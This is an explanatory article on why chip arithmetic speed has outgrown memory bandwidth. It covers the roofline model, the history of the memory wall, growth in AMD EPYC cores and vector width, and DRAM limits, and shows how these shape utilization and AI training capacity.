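# Compute, memory bandwidth and the growth of AI training capacity

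## What are compute and memory bandwidth, and why compare them?

To do arithmetic, a computer chip has to fetch numbers from memory and put the results back. Engineers call the arithmetic "compute" and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many of them a chip does per second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between the chip and its main memory. A byte is eight bits, and a number usually takes up one to eight bytes, depending on how precisely the program stores it.

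Compute and memory bandwidth are worth comparing because the slower of the two limits how fast a chip can work. Both have grown enormously since 2000, but compute has grown much faster. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the peak arithmetic speed of server chips has grown by a factor of 3 every two years, and memory bandwidth by a factor of 1.6. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips for months at a time, so if those chips spend much of the time waiting for data, a lot of expensive computing capacity goes unused. The amount depends on the computation, and for some computations it is very small.

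### A chip in one picture

A processor's cores are independent processing units that each run their own stream of instructions. Data reach them from main memory by way of the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of data the cores have just used or will probably need soon. Main memory is far larger and slower, and sits outside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the maximum rate at which data can move between main memory and the cache, and it is lower than the rate between the cache and the cores.

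The A100 is a graphics chip (GPU) that many developers have used to train AI models. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, it has 108 cores, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors, a 40 MB cache, and 80 GB of main memory with a bandwidth of up to 2,039 GB/s. The main memory is 2,000 times the size of the cache, and reading the entire memory once at full bandwidth takes about 39 milliseconds.

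An ordinary add instruction adds one pair of numbers, whereas a vector instruction adds several pairs at once. The vector width sets how many, so a core with 512-bit vectors can add eight pairs of 64-bit numbers with one instruction. Graphics chips for AI also have tensor cores, which multiply small matrices (grids of numbers, four by four for example) in one operation. A chip's peak FLOP/s is the number of cores times the FLOP each core can do per clock tick times the ticks per second. For the A100 with 16-bit numbers, that is 108 × 2,048 × 1.41 billion, or 312 trillion FLOP/s (312 TFLOP/s). This calculation does not include memory. In the 39 milliseconds the A100 takes to go through its memory once, it could do about 300 operations for every 16-bit number stored there.

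Bandwidth is easy to confuse with latency, the delay between requesting data and receiving it. John McCalpin's *SC16 Invited Talk* (2016) illustrates the difference with a processor whose memory had a latency of about 60 nanoseconds. If a core requested one 64-byte block at a time and waited for each to arrive, it would receive about 1 GB/s. With six requests under way at once, the same memory would deliver about 6.4 GB/s. A chip can therefore hide latency by keeping many requests in flight (about a hundred for a server processor of 2016), but once the memory is delivering data at its full bandwidth, more requests can't increase the rate.

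### Machine balance, arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Machine balance is a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. It is the number of floating-point operations the chip could do in the time one byte takes to arrive from memory. NVIDIA's H100 has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Its machine balance is therefore about 295 FLOP per byte.

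Arithmetic intensity has the same unit but describes the workload. It is the number of FLOP a computation does per byte it moves to or from main memory. Traffic between cores and cache does not count, so if a processor loads a number from main memory once and then uses it from the cache in fifty operations, only the one load counts. Programmers can therefore raise the intensity of some computations by arranging them to reuse data.

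Put the two together. Suppose a job consists of W FLOP and has to move Q bytes. The arithmetic takes at least W ÷ peak seconds and the movement at least Q ÷ bandwidth seconds. Chips can usually do both at once, so the job takes about as long as the slower of the two. Dividing W by that time gives the roofline rule of Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*:

**attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

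If the chip could not overlap arithmetic and memory transfers at all, their times would add up, at worst doubling the total. The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph. As intensity increases along the horizontal axis, attainable speed rises and then levels off at the chip's peak, like the outline of a roof. The corner is where intensity equals machine balance. Computations to the left of it are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed them up, while those to the right are compute-bound and don't benefit from extra bandwidth.

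A chip with a peak of 1,000 GFLOP/s (billion FLOP per second) and a bandwidth of 100 GB/s has a machine balance of 10 FLOP per byte. If it adds two vectors, each a list of a billion 64-bit numbers, every addition reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one. *The STREAM Benchmark* (McCalpin, 1996) counts this as 24 bytes for one FLOP, an intensity of about 0.04 FLOP per byte. The rule gives a speed of 100 ÷ 24, or roughly 4.2 GFLOP/s. The additions take 0.001 seconds, while moving the data takes 0.24 seconds.

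| Chip | Machine balance (FLOP per byte) | Speed of vector addition | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GFLOP/s, 100 GB/s | 10 | 4.2 GFLOP/s | 0.42% |
| Twice the cores, same memory | 20 | 4.2 GFLOP/s | 0.21% |
| Same cores, twice the bandwidth | 5 | 8.3 GFLOP/s | 0.83% |

Even this speed is slightly too high for many processors, because the cache first reads the place in memory that the program is about to overwrite. Georg Hager, who writes on processor performance, therefore counts 32 bytes per addition where McCalpin counts 24, which would lower the speed to about 3.1 GFLOP/s. On AI chips, the advertised peak is usually that of the tensor cores, while vector addition runs on other, slower units, so the gap between its speed and the advertised peak is only partly due to memory bandwidth. Vector addition is still memory-bound on those units, but by a smaller margin. Multiplying two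 large matrices is instead limited by compute, because the chip uses each number in many operations once it has loaded it.

Williams and colleagues compared two real chips that come close to the table's second row, AMD's two-core Opteron X2 and its four-core successor, the X4. Each core in the X4 could also do twice as much arithmetic, so peak compute rose slightly more than fourfold. But both chips fit the same socket, with the same connections to memory, so their peak bandwidth was the same. The corner of the roofline therefore moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte, and a program with an intensity of 1 or less gained nothing from the extra arithmetic.

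The roofline shows the maximum speed a program can reach, and a program can run far below it. NVIDIA gives the example of a single thread (one sequence of instructions) that reads 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations on them. Its intensity of 1,000 operations per byte is far to the right of the corner on any chip mentioned here. But one thread cannot occupy thousands of arithmetic units, so nearly the whole GPU is idle and latency limits the program's speed.

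### Where the idea of a memory wall came from

People worried about this problem before it had a name. Gholami and colleagues quote John Ousterhout, who concluded from operating-system benchmarks in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processor speed. In 1991 McCalpin introduced STREAM, a benchmark that times four simple operations, including vector addition, on lists too long to fit in the cache. By then, according to insideHPC's *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* (2016), peak arithmetic speed was no longer an adequate measure of how fast many applications would run.

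In *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance*, from the mid-1990s, McCalpin used STREAM to measure the machine balance of computers of the day. He divided each machine's peak arithmetic speed by its sustained bandwidth, because the peak bandwidths that manufacturers quoted were often many times what real programs got. He counted FLOP per memory access, so for 64-bit numbers the per-byte figure is an eighth of his. Machines in which several processors with caches shared one memory typically sustained only 5–10% of the bandwidth that their arithmetic units needed. He also ran an ocean simulation on a wide range of machines. Its speed followed sustained bandwidth closely, and the standard floating-point benchmark predicted it poorly.

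The trend in machine balance looked worse than its level at the time. Processors were improving by about 80% a year and memory by about 7%. McCalpin's *Recent Historical Trends* (1996) used these rates to derive an expected rise in machine balance of 73% a year. (Dividing 1.80 by 1.07 gives 68%; he seems to have subtracted the rates instead.) The products of DEC, SGI and the IBM PC line followed that curve closely from 1990 to 1995. IBM's RS/6000 workstations did not, because IBM had widened the connection to memory, which made the machines considerably more expensive. A manufacturer could therefore hold machine balance steady if customers would pay for it.

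Wulf and McKee (1995) gave the problem its name in *Hitting the Memory Wall*. Their argument is a short calculation about latency. If a share p of memory accesses are served from the cache in one processor cycle, and the rest go to main memory and take t cycles, the average access takes p + (1 − p) × t cycles. They assumed an almost ideal cache, which misses only when a program first uses a piece of data, and put such misses at 1%. They also assumed that every fifth instruction uses memory, so once the average access takes more than five cycles, memory alone determines how long a program takes, and a faster processor does not shorten it.

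"Hitting the Memory Wall" started with main memory four times slower than the cache. If processor speed grew 80% a year and memory speed 7%, a cache miss would take around 725 cycles ten years later. Even if only 1% of accesses missed, those misses would then account for most of the average access time. The paper forecast an average of 1.52 cycles per access in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010, but added that the prediction was "probably wrong too", like every earlier forecast of an end to faster computers.

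Wulf and McKee's forecast was wrong. Caches grew from kilobytes to megabytes and gained extra levels, which they had not taken into account, as HPCwire's *up against the memory wall* (2008) notes. A later critique, *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, identifies the main error as the assumption of a fixed miss rate. The criticism is fair, but larger caches help only programs that reuse their data. The vector addition above uses each number once, so a larger cache would not speed it up. By 2008 clock speeds had stalled, but HPCwire found that the gap between processors and memory was still widening because manufacturers kept adding cores. More cores request more data at the same time, so the problem has gradually shifted from latency, which Wulf and McKee wrote about, toward bandwidth.

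### What training a neural network consists of

A neural network can be treated here as a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in matrices. Training starts with a batch of examples, which for a language model are short pieces of text called tokens. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the batch by one weight matrix after another to produce a prediction. In the backward pass, it multiplies by the same matrices in reverse order to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly and takes the next batch. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass about twice that, so the European Union's Joint Research Centre estimates the total at 6 × parameters × tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes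 about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Matrix multiplications account for nearly all of those FLOP. Between them are small steps that process each number separately, such as setting negative values to zero, for which NVIDIA gives an intensity of 0.25 FLOP per byte. The weight update is another such step, much like vector addition. These steps add almost no FLOP, but they take time, and they are far down the slope of the roofline.

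### How much training a set of chips can do

Training capacity is the total computation that developers can apply to training in a given period. For a single run it comes from four factors:

**training computation = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time**

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, under which some obligations depend on how much computation went into a model. In one example, a model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

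Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that a training run turns into useful model computation. Developers usually report it as model FLOP utilization, or MFU. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the FLOP that the model needs per token, and divide by the combined peak of all the chips. Work that the chips repeat, for instance to save memory, does not count. The Joint Research Centre puts typical values for language models between 20% and 60%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for a run in steady operation on NVIDIA's B300 chips, near the bottom of that range.

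Utilization greatly affects how long training takes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100 chips. At a constant 40% utilization, that would take 68 days, and at 20% it would take 136.

MFU figures need to be read with care. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that in memory-bound work the standard "GPU utilization" reading, which shows how busy the chip is, can stay high while MFU drops. MFU also depends on which peak is used. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a run that computes with 4-bit numbers can score above 100% against the 16-bit peak, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes. A low MFU does not prove that memory bandwidth is the limit, because chips also lose time to the links between them and to steps that must happen in order. In the Beam run, warming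 up again after restarts lowered average MFU from 21% to 18%.

The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth directly affects utilization. Of the other three factors, it doesn't affect peak FLOP/s, which is a property of the cores, or training time, which the developer chooses. When work is entirely memory-bound, utilization can be no higher than arithmetic intensity divided by machine balance. Since machine balance is peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth, multiplying this limit by peak FLOP/s gives bandwidth × intensity. In this case, a chip with twice the peak FLOP/s but the same memory bandwidth trains no faster.

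Real training mixes both kinds of work, so the effect is more gradual. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, with 90 spent on matrix multiplications at peak compute and 10 on memory-bound work. Utilization is about 90%. Doubling peak compute without changing memory bandwidth shortens the step to 55 milliseconds and lowers utilization to 82%. Doubling it again shortens the step to 32.5 milliseconds and lowers utilization to 69%. Each generation is still faster, but by less than the increase in peak compute.

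The gap between compute and memory bandwidth can also affect how many chips a developer can buy. Manufacturers can increase bandwidth by using more expensive memory, as IBM did with its workstations, but a developer with a fixed budget then gets fewer chips.

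## How did cores and vector width multiply a processor's arithmetic?

Peak FLOP/s, one of the factors in training computation, is itself the product of clock frequency, FLOP per clock cycle per core and number of cores, as in the A100 calculation earlier. In the 2021 update of his talk on system balance, McCalpin breaks the middle part down further:

**FLOP per cycle per core = arithmetic units × numbers per vector × FLOP per number**

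The last term is 2 on chips with fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c in a single pass. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of such steps, so AI training can use the instruction nearly all the time.

*The memory performance gap*, a tutorial page on supercomputers, compares Intel's Pentium Pro of 1996 with AMD's EPYC 9755, a server processor launched in 2024. The Pentium Pro had one core, ran at 200 MHz and did one FLOP per cycle, for a peak of 0.2 GFLOP/s. The EPYC 9755 reaches 11,059 GFLOP/s, or 55,296 times as much. That increase is the product of 13.5 from clock speed, 32 from the work each core does per cycle and 128 from the number of cores. Most of the increase in clock speed came before 2005, when desktop processors already ran above 3 GHz.

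### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Until about 2004, smaller transistors made processors faster in two ways. They switched more quickly, so designers could raise the clock, and more of them fit on a chip, so a core could do more in each cycle. Kogge and Resnick (2014), in *Yearly Update*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories on the future of supercomputers, explain what went wrong with the clock. The power that a circuit turns into heat is

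**P = a × C × F × V²**

where F is the clock frequency and V the operating voltage. C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch the circuit, and a is the share of it that switches in an average cycle.

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of S, they can fit S² as many transistors into the same area. Each has 1/S of the capacitance and can switch S times as fast. A transistor's switching power is proportional to its capacitance, its switching speed and the square of its voltage. If engineers also divide the voltage by S, the power per square millimetre changes by a factor of S² × 1/S × S × 1/S² = 1, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and the industry roughly followed it for decades.

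It depended on lowering the voltage with each shrink, but transistors perform worse below about 1 volt, so by 2004 the voltage had nearly stopped falling. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink multiplies the heat per area by S² if designers raise the clock as far as the transistors allow. A generation that doubles the number of transistors (S ≈ 1.4) then doubles the heat. If designers leave the clock alone, the heat still rises by 40%.

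Heat was a much bigger obstacle than the cost of electricity. McCalpin estimates that a year's power for a server processor, including cooling, cost only 5–7% of its purchase price. Customers could have paid for more power, but removing the heat from a small package was difficult. Kogge and Resnick add that the most complex single cores had also stopped yielding more performance, so designers could not simply use the extra transistors to make a single core more sophisticated.

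The change is easy to see in Kogge and Resnick's three-year averages for the ten fastest supercomputers of each year. Before 2004, clock speeds rose steadily, in some periods by more than 50% a year, and each processor had one core. After 2004, clock speeds were essentially flat, while the number of cores per processor grew by about 30% a year. Whole-machine speed on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves large systems of equations, grew by about 80% a year throughout.

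The power formula also shows why adding cores increased peak FLOP/s with less extra power than raising the clock. If a designer raises the clock by 20% and has to raise the voltage by 20% to keep the circuit reliable, power goes up by 73% (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). Adding 20% more cores at the old clock and voltage gives the same increase in peak FLOP/s but raises power by only about 20%. However, extra cores only help programs that can use them, while a faster clock speeds up every program.

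### Wider vectors

A core has to fetch, decode and schedule every instruction before it does any arithmetic. A vector instruction spreads this overhead over several numbers, so wider vectors add arithmetic without a matching increase in control circuitry. Vectors on Intel and AMD's x86 processors grew from 128 bits with SSE in 1999 to 256 bits with AVX in 2011 and 512 bits in 2017, according to Ignore Previous Directions' *Hardware has changed* (2025). Vectors of these widths hold two, four and eight 64-bit numbers, although SSE couldn't do arithmetic on 64-bit numbers until its second version.

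These are the dates of the instructions, and hardware that executed them at full width often came later. A core can accept a wide instruction and carry it out in pieces. The first EPYC, from 2017, accepted 256-bit instructions but split each one into two 128-bit operations, because its data paths were 128 bits wide (AMD, 2017). So six years after AVX came out, a program on this chip got no more peak arithmetic from 256-bit vectors than from 128-bit ones.

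The EPYC 8005, a 2026 processor for telecoms equipment, also splits instructions, but larger ones. It runs each 512-bit instruction as two 256-bit halves in consecutive cycles (AMD, 2026). Programs may still gain a little because the core has fewer instructions to handle, and AMD reports that many workloads use less energy this way. But peak FLOP/s depends on the width of the hardware rather than the width of the instruction, and the EPYC 9755's hardware is the full 512 bits wide.

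Shorter numbers increase the count further, because a 512-bit vector holds eight 64-bit numbers but thirty-two 16-bit ones. HotHardware's *AMD Confirms Zen 6 CPUs Will Support AVX512* reports that Zen 6, AMD's newest core design, adds instructions for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. The figures below are for 64-bit numbers ("double precision"), the usual standard in scientific computing. AI chips get much of their higher peak speed from shorter numbers and tensor cores.

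### More cores

AMD's EPYC line is a useful record of core counts because it went through six generations between 2017 and 2026. The table omits the third, which did not raise the maximum core count. Since the 2022 generation, AMD has offered two kinds of core. The smaller kind takes up less area, uses less power and usually runs at a lower clock speed, so more of them fit into one processor.

| Generation launched in | Most full-size cores | Most smaller cores |
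|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32 | – |
| 2019 | 64 | – |
| 2022 | 96 | 128 |
| 2024 | 128 | 192 |
| 2026 | 96 or 128 | 256 |

The figures up to 2024 are from *Ignore Previous Directions*, which describes a fourfold increase in cores over eight years as "doubling every two years", though it is a doubling every four. With the smaller cores included, the count rose eightfold from 2017 to 2026, or about 26% a year, slightly below the 30% that Kogge and Resnick found for supercomputers after 2004.

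The sources disagree about the maximum number of full-size cores in AMD's 2026 Epyc processors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* gives 128, while XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* gives 96. If XPU.pub is right, the maximum fell for the first time, and AMD's 128-core model uses the smaller cores.

AMD can fit this many cores into a processor partly because an EPYC is several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. The 256-core model has eight compute dies with 32 cores each, plus separate dies for the connections to memory and other devices. AMD also switches off some of the cores on a die to sell models with fewer cores and a large cache.

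Using more, smaller cores raises a processor's peak arithmetic rate by less than it raises the core count. In AMD's data sheet for the 2024 generation, the 192-core EPYC 9965 and the 128-core EPYC 9755 both have a power rating of 500 watts, but their base clocks are 2.25 and 2.7 GHz. Assuming that both kinds of core do the same work per cycle, the 9965 has 50% more cores but only 25% more peak FLOP/s at these clocks.

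### From 32 cores in 2017 to 128 in 2024

AMD's specifications for the EPYC 7601, the top model of the first generation, list 32 cores and a base clock of 2.2 GHz, the speed the chip is meant to sustain under load. According to the programming guide, each core has four floating-point pipes, which can each start one operation per cycle on 128 bits, or two 64-bit numbers. Two of the pipes do multiplications and fused multiply-adds, and two do additions. Peak figures usually count only the multiply-adds, which gives 2 pipes × 2 numbers × 2 FLOP = 8 FLOP per cycle. A program that multiplies and adds in separate instructions can reach the same 8 by keeping all four pipes busy. The whole chip's peak is therefore 32 × 8 × 2.2 billion, or 563 GFLOP/s.

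A core in the EPYC 9755 can also start two multiply-adds per cycle, but each handles eight numbers. That makes 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 FLOP per cycle. With 128 cores at 2.7 GHz, the peak is 128 × 32 × 2.7 billion, or about 11 TFLOP/s.

| | EPYC 7601 (2017) | EPYC 9755 (2024) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 32 | 128 | 4× |
| Multiply-add units per core | 2 | 2 | 1× |
| 64-bit numbers per vector | 2 | 8 | 4× |
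| FLOP per multiply-add | 2 | 2 | 1× |
| Base clock | 2.2 GHz | 2.7 GHz | 1.23× |
| **Peak, double precision** | **563 GFLOP/s** | **11,059 GFLOP/s** | **19.6×** |

Cores and vector width each contributed a factor of 4, which together make a factor of 16 in the 19.6-fold increase in peak FLOP/s. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, cores and vector width each account for 47% of the growth and clock speed for 7%. Peak FLOP/s rose by about 50% a year over this period, at the low end of McCalpin's range of 50–60%. If only clock speed had improved, the rise would have been less than 3% a year.

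The ratio depends a little on which clock speed one uses. It is 20.5 with the maximum boost clocks of 3.2 and 4.1 GHz, which the chips reach when they have power and cooling to spare. AMD's data sheet for the first generation also lists a boost clock of 2.7 GHz for all 32 cores at once. The 9755's base clock is the same, so comparing those two gives a ratio of 16. That presumably understates the newer chip's gain, because its all-core boost would be higher than its base clock.

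AMD also raised the power limit 2.8-fold, from 180 to 500 watts. Peak FLOP/s per watt therefore grew about sevenfold, and the rest of the 19.6-fold increase in peak FLOP/s came from the higher power limit.

### The server chips of 2026

AMD presented its sixth EPYC generation in July 2026. The top model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 of the smaller cores, a base clock of 2.55 GHz and a power rating of 600 watts. Its Zen 6 design still has 512-bit vectors. It runs them at full width, with fused multiply-add, according to a developer document covered in Tom's Hardware's *AMD pubs first Zen 6 document for developers*. The chip's performance counters do not directly give the number of multiply-add units, so the 2026 peaks below assume two per core, as before.

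| Processor | Cores | Base clock | Power | Peak, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9755 (2024) | 128 | 2.7 GHz | 500 W | 11.1 TFLOP/s |
| EPYC 9965 (2024) | 192 smaller | 2.25 GHz | 500 W | 13.8 TFLOP/s |
| EPYC 9756 (2026) | 128 | 3.15 GHz | 500 W | 12.9 TFLOP/s |
| EPYC 9996 (2026) | 256 smaller | 2.55 GHz | 600 W | 20.9 TFLOP/s |

On this assumption, the highest peak in the EPYC line rose by 51% from 2024 to 2026, all of it from a third more cores and a 13% faster clock. That is about 26% a year, roughly half the earlier rate, because AMD did not widen the vector hardware again in 2026. Much of the growth from 2017 to 2024 came from widening it from 128 to 512 bits. Two generations are too few to call the slowdown a trend. The next big increase per core may come from instructions that work on whole matrices, like the tensor cores in graphics chips. XPU.pub expects AMD to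 introduce its version, the AI Compute Extensions, with the Zen 7 cores in 2028.

Other manufacturers have chosen quite different core counts. Intel's Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, and its newer Xeon 6+ line has between 144 and 288 simpler ones, which according to XPU.pub do less per cycle than AMD's smaller cores and run at lower clocks. AMD's *World’s Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic Era* lists NVIDIA's Vera with 88. Intel sells the processor with the most cores in this group, but whether it has the highest peak also depends on the clock and the FLOP per cycle.

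### What peak figures leave out

The peak formula uses a fixed clock, but wide vector instructions switch a lot of circuitry at once, which raises a × C in the power formula. If the chip is already at its power limit, the clock has to slow down. McCalpin gives the example of Intel's Haswell-generation Xeon E5 v3, which could run LINPACK or matrix multiplication on only half of its cores before it reached its power limit and had to slow down. The gap between base and boost clocks can be large on recent chips too. For the EPYC 9745, another 128-core model, AMD specifies a base clock of 2.4 GHz and an all-core boost of 3.45 GHz, which is 44% higher. Peaks calculated from the boost clock can therefore be well above what a chip sustains in heavy arithmetic. The EPYC 8005 avoids the drop in clock speed by using 256-bit data paths, but it does half the FLOP per cycle.

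A program also has to be parallel in every way that the chip is. Take one that runs on a single core and starts one ordinary addition per cycle. On the EPYC 7601 it uses 1/256 of the peak, and on the EPYC 9755 1/4,096. At base clocks its speed goes from 2.2 to 2.7 GFLOP/s, so in seven years it has gained 23% from a chip whose peak is almost twenty times higher. (Real programs gained more than this, because newer cores are also better at keeping their units busy.)

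Even a small part of a program that has to run in sequence limits how much extra cores can speed it up. By Amdahl's law, a program that can spread 95% of its work over n cores speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/n). It runs 12.5 times as fast on 32 cores as on one, and 17.4 times as fast on 128, so quadrupling the cores makes it only 39% faster. The same law applies to vectors, where any work that the compiler or programmer fails to arrange in groups of eight leaves most of the unit idle. Matrix multiplication is little affected by either problem because it consists of a huge number of multiply-adds that mostly do not depend on one another.

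The benefit varies from program to program. In AMD's own tests, which Tom's Hardware published, the EPYC 9996 ran a search for similar vectors 59% faster than the 9965, and a web server 18% faster. Peak FLOP/s rose by 51%, but a web server does little floating-point arithmetic. The vector search may also have benefited from the newer chip's larger cache and faster memory. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* reports an 18-fold increase in throughput since the first EPYC of 2017, while, by the calculation above, peak double-precision arithmetic grew 37-fold.

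The formula also applies only when the numbers are already in the core. For a desktop processor with Zen 5 cores, which the EPYC 9755 also uses, Numberworld's *Zen5 AVX512 Teardown* (2024) starts from a measured memory bandwidth of about 60 GB/s. That is enough for a little under one billion 512-bit loads per second, while the cores together can execute more than 300 billion vector instructions per second. A program that streams its data from memory would therefore need at least 340 vector instructions per load to keep the cores busy, but adding up a list of numbers takes only one per load.

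## Why did memory bandwidth grow more slowly?

Peak memory bandwidth is also a product:

**memory bandwidth = channels × bytes per transfer × transfers per second**

A channel is a set of wires that connects the processor to one or two memory modules and carries 64 bits (8 bytes) per transfer. The EPYC 9755 has 12 channels that each make 6 billion transfers per second, so its peak bandwidth is 12 × 8 × 6 billion bytes per second, or 576 GB/s. According to *The memory performance gap*, the Pentium Pro of 1996 had a single 64-bit connection running at 66 MHz, which gives about 0.53 GB/s. From the Pentium Pro to the EPYC 9755, bandwidth grew about 1,100-fold and peak FLOP/s 55,000-fold.

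Adding channels multiplied bandwidth by 12, and faster transfers multiplied it by 91. Transfers did not get wider, because a channel still has 64 data wires. Widening a channel requires more wires between the processor and its memory, while widening vectors only requires more wires inside a core.

### Pins

Those wires leave the processor through pins, the metal contacts on its package. A DDR module, the standard kind of server memory, has 288 contacts. *A Case for CXL-Centric Server Processors* (Cho, Saxena and colleagues, 2023) counts at least 160 per channel that run to the processor. Only 64 carry data, and the rest carry addresses, commands, timing signals and error-correction bits. The EPYC 7601's package has 4,094 contacts, according to WikiChip, so its eight memory channels, at 160 pins each, use nearly a third of them. The processor also needs pins for power and for input and output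 (I/O), such as storage and network cards.

Pins take up area and power and make the package harder to design, so the number of pins on a processor has doubled only about every six years. Each memory channel also needs its own control circuitry on the chip. Cho and colleagues estimate that in a 2020-era manufacturing process this circuitry took as much area as 1.7 of AMD's Zen 3 cores, or about 11 MB of cache. Designers must therefore give up cores or cache for each channel they add. AMD went from 8 channels in 2017 to 16 in 2026, while its maximum core count rose from 32 to 256.

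The serial links that connect processors to I/O devices move about four times as much data per pin as a DDR channel. Compute Express Link (CXL), a newer standard, lets processors reach memory over these links, but converting the signals adds latency. Cho and colleagues put this at 25–30 nanoseconds for the simplest devices, while *Pushing the Memory Bandwidth Wall with CXL-enabled Idle I/O Bandwidth Harvesting* (Kadiyala and Daglis, 2025) puts it at 50 to over 100 nanoseconds.

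Cho and colleagues simulated a server that reached all its memory through CXL, and it ran a range of programs 1.52 times as fast on average. Kadiyala and Daglis propose keeping DDR and borrowing idle I/O bandwidth, which sped up memory-intensive programs by up to 1.3 times. So far, data center operators have mostly been interested in CXL for adding memory capacity. Microsoft's Azure already uses it that way, according to *Octopus* (2025).

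### Slow cells behind fast wires

Main memory consists of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. To read a bit, the memory chip connects a whole row of capacitors to long wires, amplifies the small change in voltage, and then restores the charge, because reading drains it. The row cycle time is the minimum time between opening one row and opening another in the same section of the chip, called a bank.

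This time has barely improved. *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems* (2022), using 58 data sheets from manufacturers, reports that the median row cycle time fell by 2.89% a year from 1970 to 2000 but by only 1.53% a year from 2000 to 2015, or about 21% over those 15 years. *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues, 2024) found little or no further improvement in the delay for opening a row over the most recent decade. Over roughly two decades, memory capacity grew 128-fold and bandwidth 20-fold, while latency improved by a factor of only 1.3, according to *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (Chang, 2017).

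Memory makers raised bandwidth by fetching more bits in each access and sending them out faster. For every data wire, the first DDR chips fetched 2 bits per access, DDR2 fetched 4 and DDR3 fetched 8. The number in a name like DDR-400 is millions of transfers per second, so DDR-400, DDR2-800 and DDR3-1600 all made about 200 million accesses per second internally. DDR4 still fetched 8 bits but reached higher speeds by alternating between groups of banks. DDR5 fetches 16 bits.

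The drawback is a larger minimum transfer. With 64 data wires and 8 bits per wire, the minimum is 64 bytes, which is also the size of a cache line, the block in which most processors move data between memory and cache. DDR5 would have doubled this to 128 bytes, so its designers split each channel into two halves of 32 data wires. A program that needs one 8-byte number still has to fetch 64 bytes.

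Slow cells also require many banks to work at once. If every access opens a new row and each cycle takes 45 nanoseconds, one bank delivers 64 bytes per cycle, or about 1.4 GB/s. A DDR5-6000 channel then needs about 34 busy banks to reach its peak of 48 GB/s. Programs that read memory in order need fewer, because they take many blocks from a row while it is open.

The wires also limit bandwidth, because at higher transfer rates each bit lasts for less time, and reflections and interference make it harder to read correctly. A second module on the same wires makes this worse. AMD's data sheet for the 2024 EPYC generation therefore lists the top speed of 6,400 million transfers per second with one module per channel, but the maximum capacity of 6 TB with two modules per channel (AMD, 2025). McCalpin adds that memory makers have concentrated on increasing capacity rather than bandwidth.

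### From DDR to DDR5

| Year | Processor | Memory | Channels | Peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | AMD Opteron | DDR-400 | 2 | 6.4 GB/s |
| 2010 | Intel Xeon X5680 | DDR3-1333 | 3 | 32 GB/s |
| 2017 | AMD EPYC 7601 | DDR4-2666 | 8 | 171 GB/s |
| 2019 | AMD EPYC 7002 series | DDR4-3200 | 8 | 205 GB/s |
| 2023 | Intel Xeon Max 9480 | DDR5-4800 | 8 | 307 GB/s |
| 2024 | AMD EPYC 9755 | DDR5-6000 | 12 | 576 GB/s |

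Bandwidth rose 90-fold from 2005 to 2024, or about 27% a year. Transfer rates grew by 15% a year and the number of channels by 10%. The table covers high-end processors from two manufacturers, so the 27% figure depends on which ones are included, but it is not far from the 23% a year that McCalpin gives for memory bandwidth per processor.

Memory bandwidth grew faster before 1995. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a report on American supercomputing, puts growth at 38% a year from 1982 to 2004 as a whole, but at only 23% a year after 1995. Until then, processor bandwidth had been growing faster than the bandwidth of individual memory chips. Once processor bandwidth reached about 16 times that of a single chip, it could grow only about as fast as chip bandwidth.

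The National Research Council blamed the market for the slow growth and argued that the industry was far from any physical limit. In 2001, manufacturers could already make chips with over 1,000 Gbit/s of pin bandwidth, but a typical microprocessor had 38 Gbit/s. Graphics card memory was several times faster than ordinary memory. Manufacturers designed ordinary processors and memory for PCs and business servers, whose buyers would not have gained enough from extra bandwidth to pay for it. Scientific users could buy processors with more bandwidth relative to compute, such as the NEC SX-6, a supercomputer processor with a machine balance of about 0.25 FLOP per byte, compared with 1.1 for an Intel Xeon of the time.

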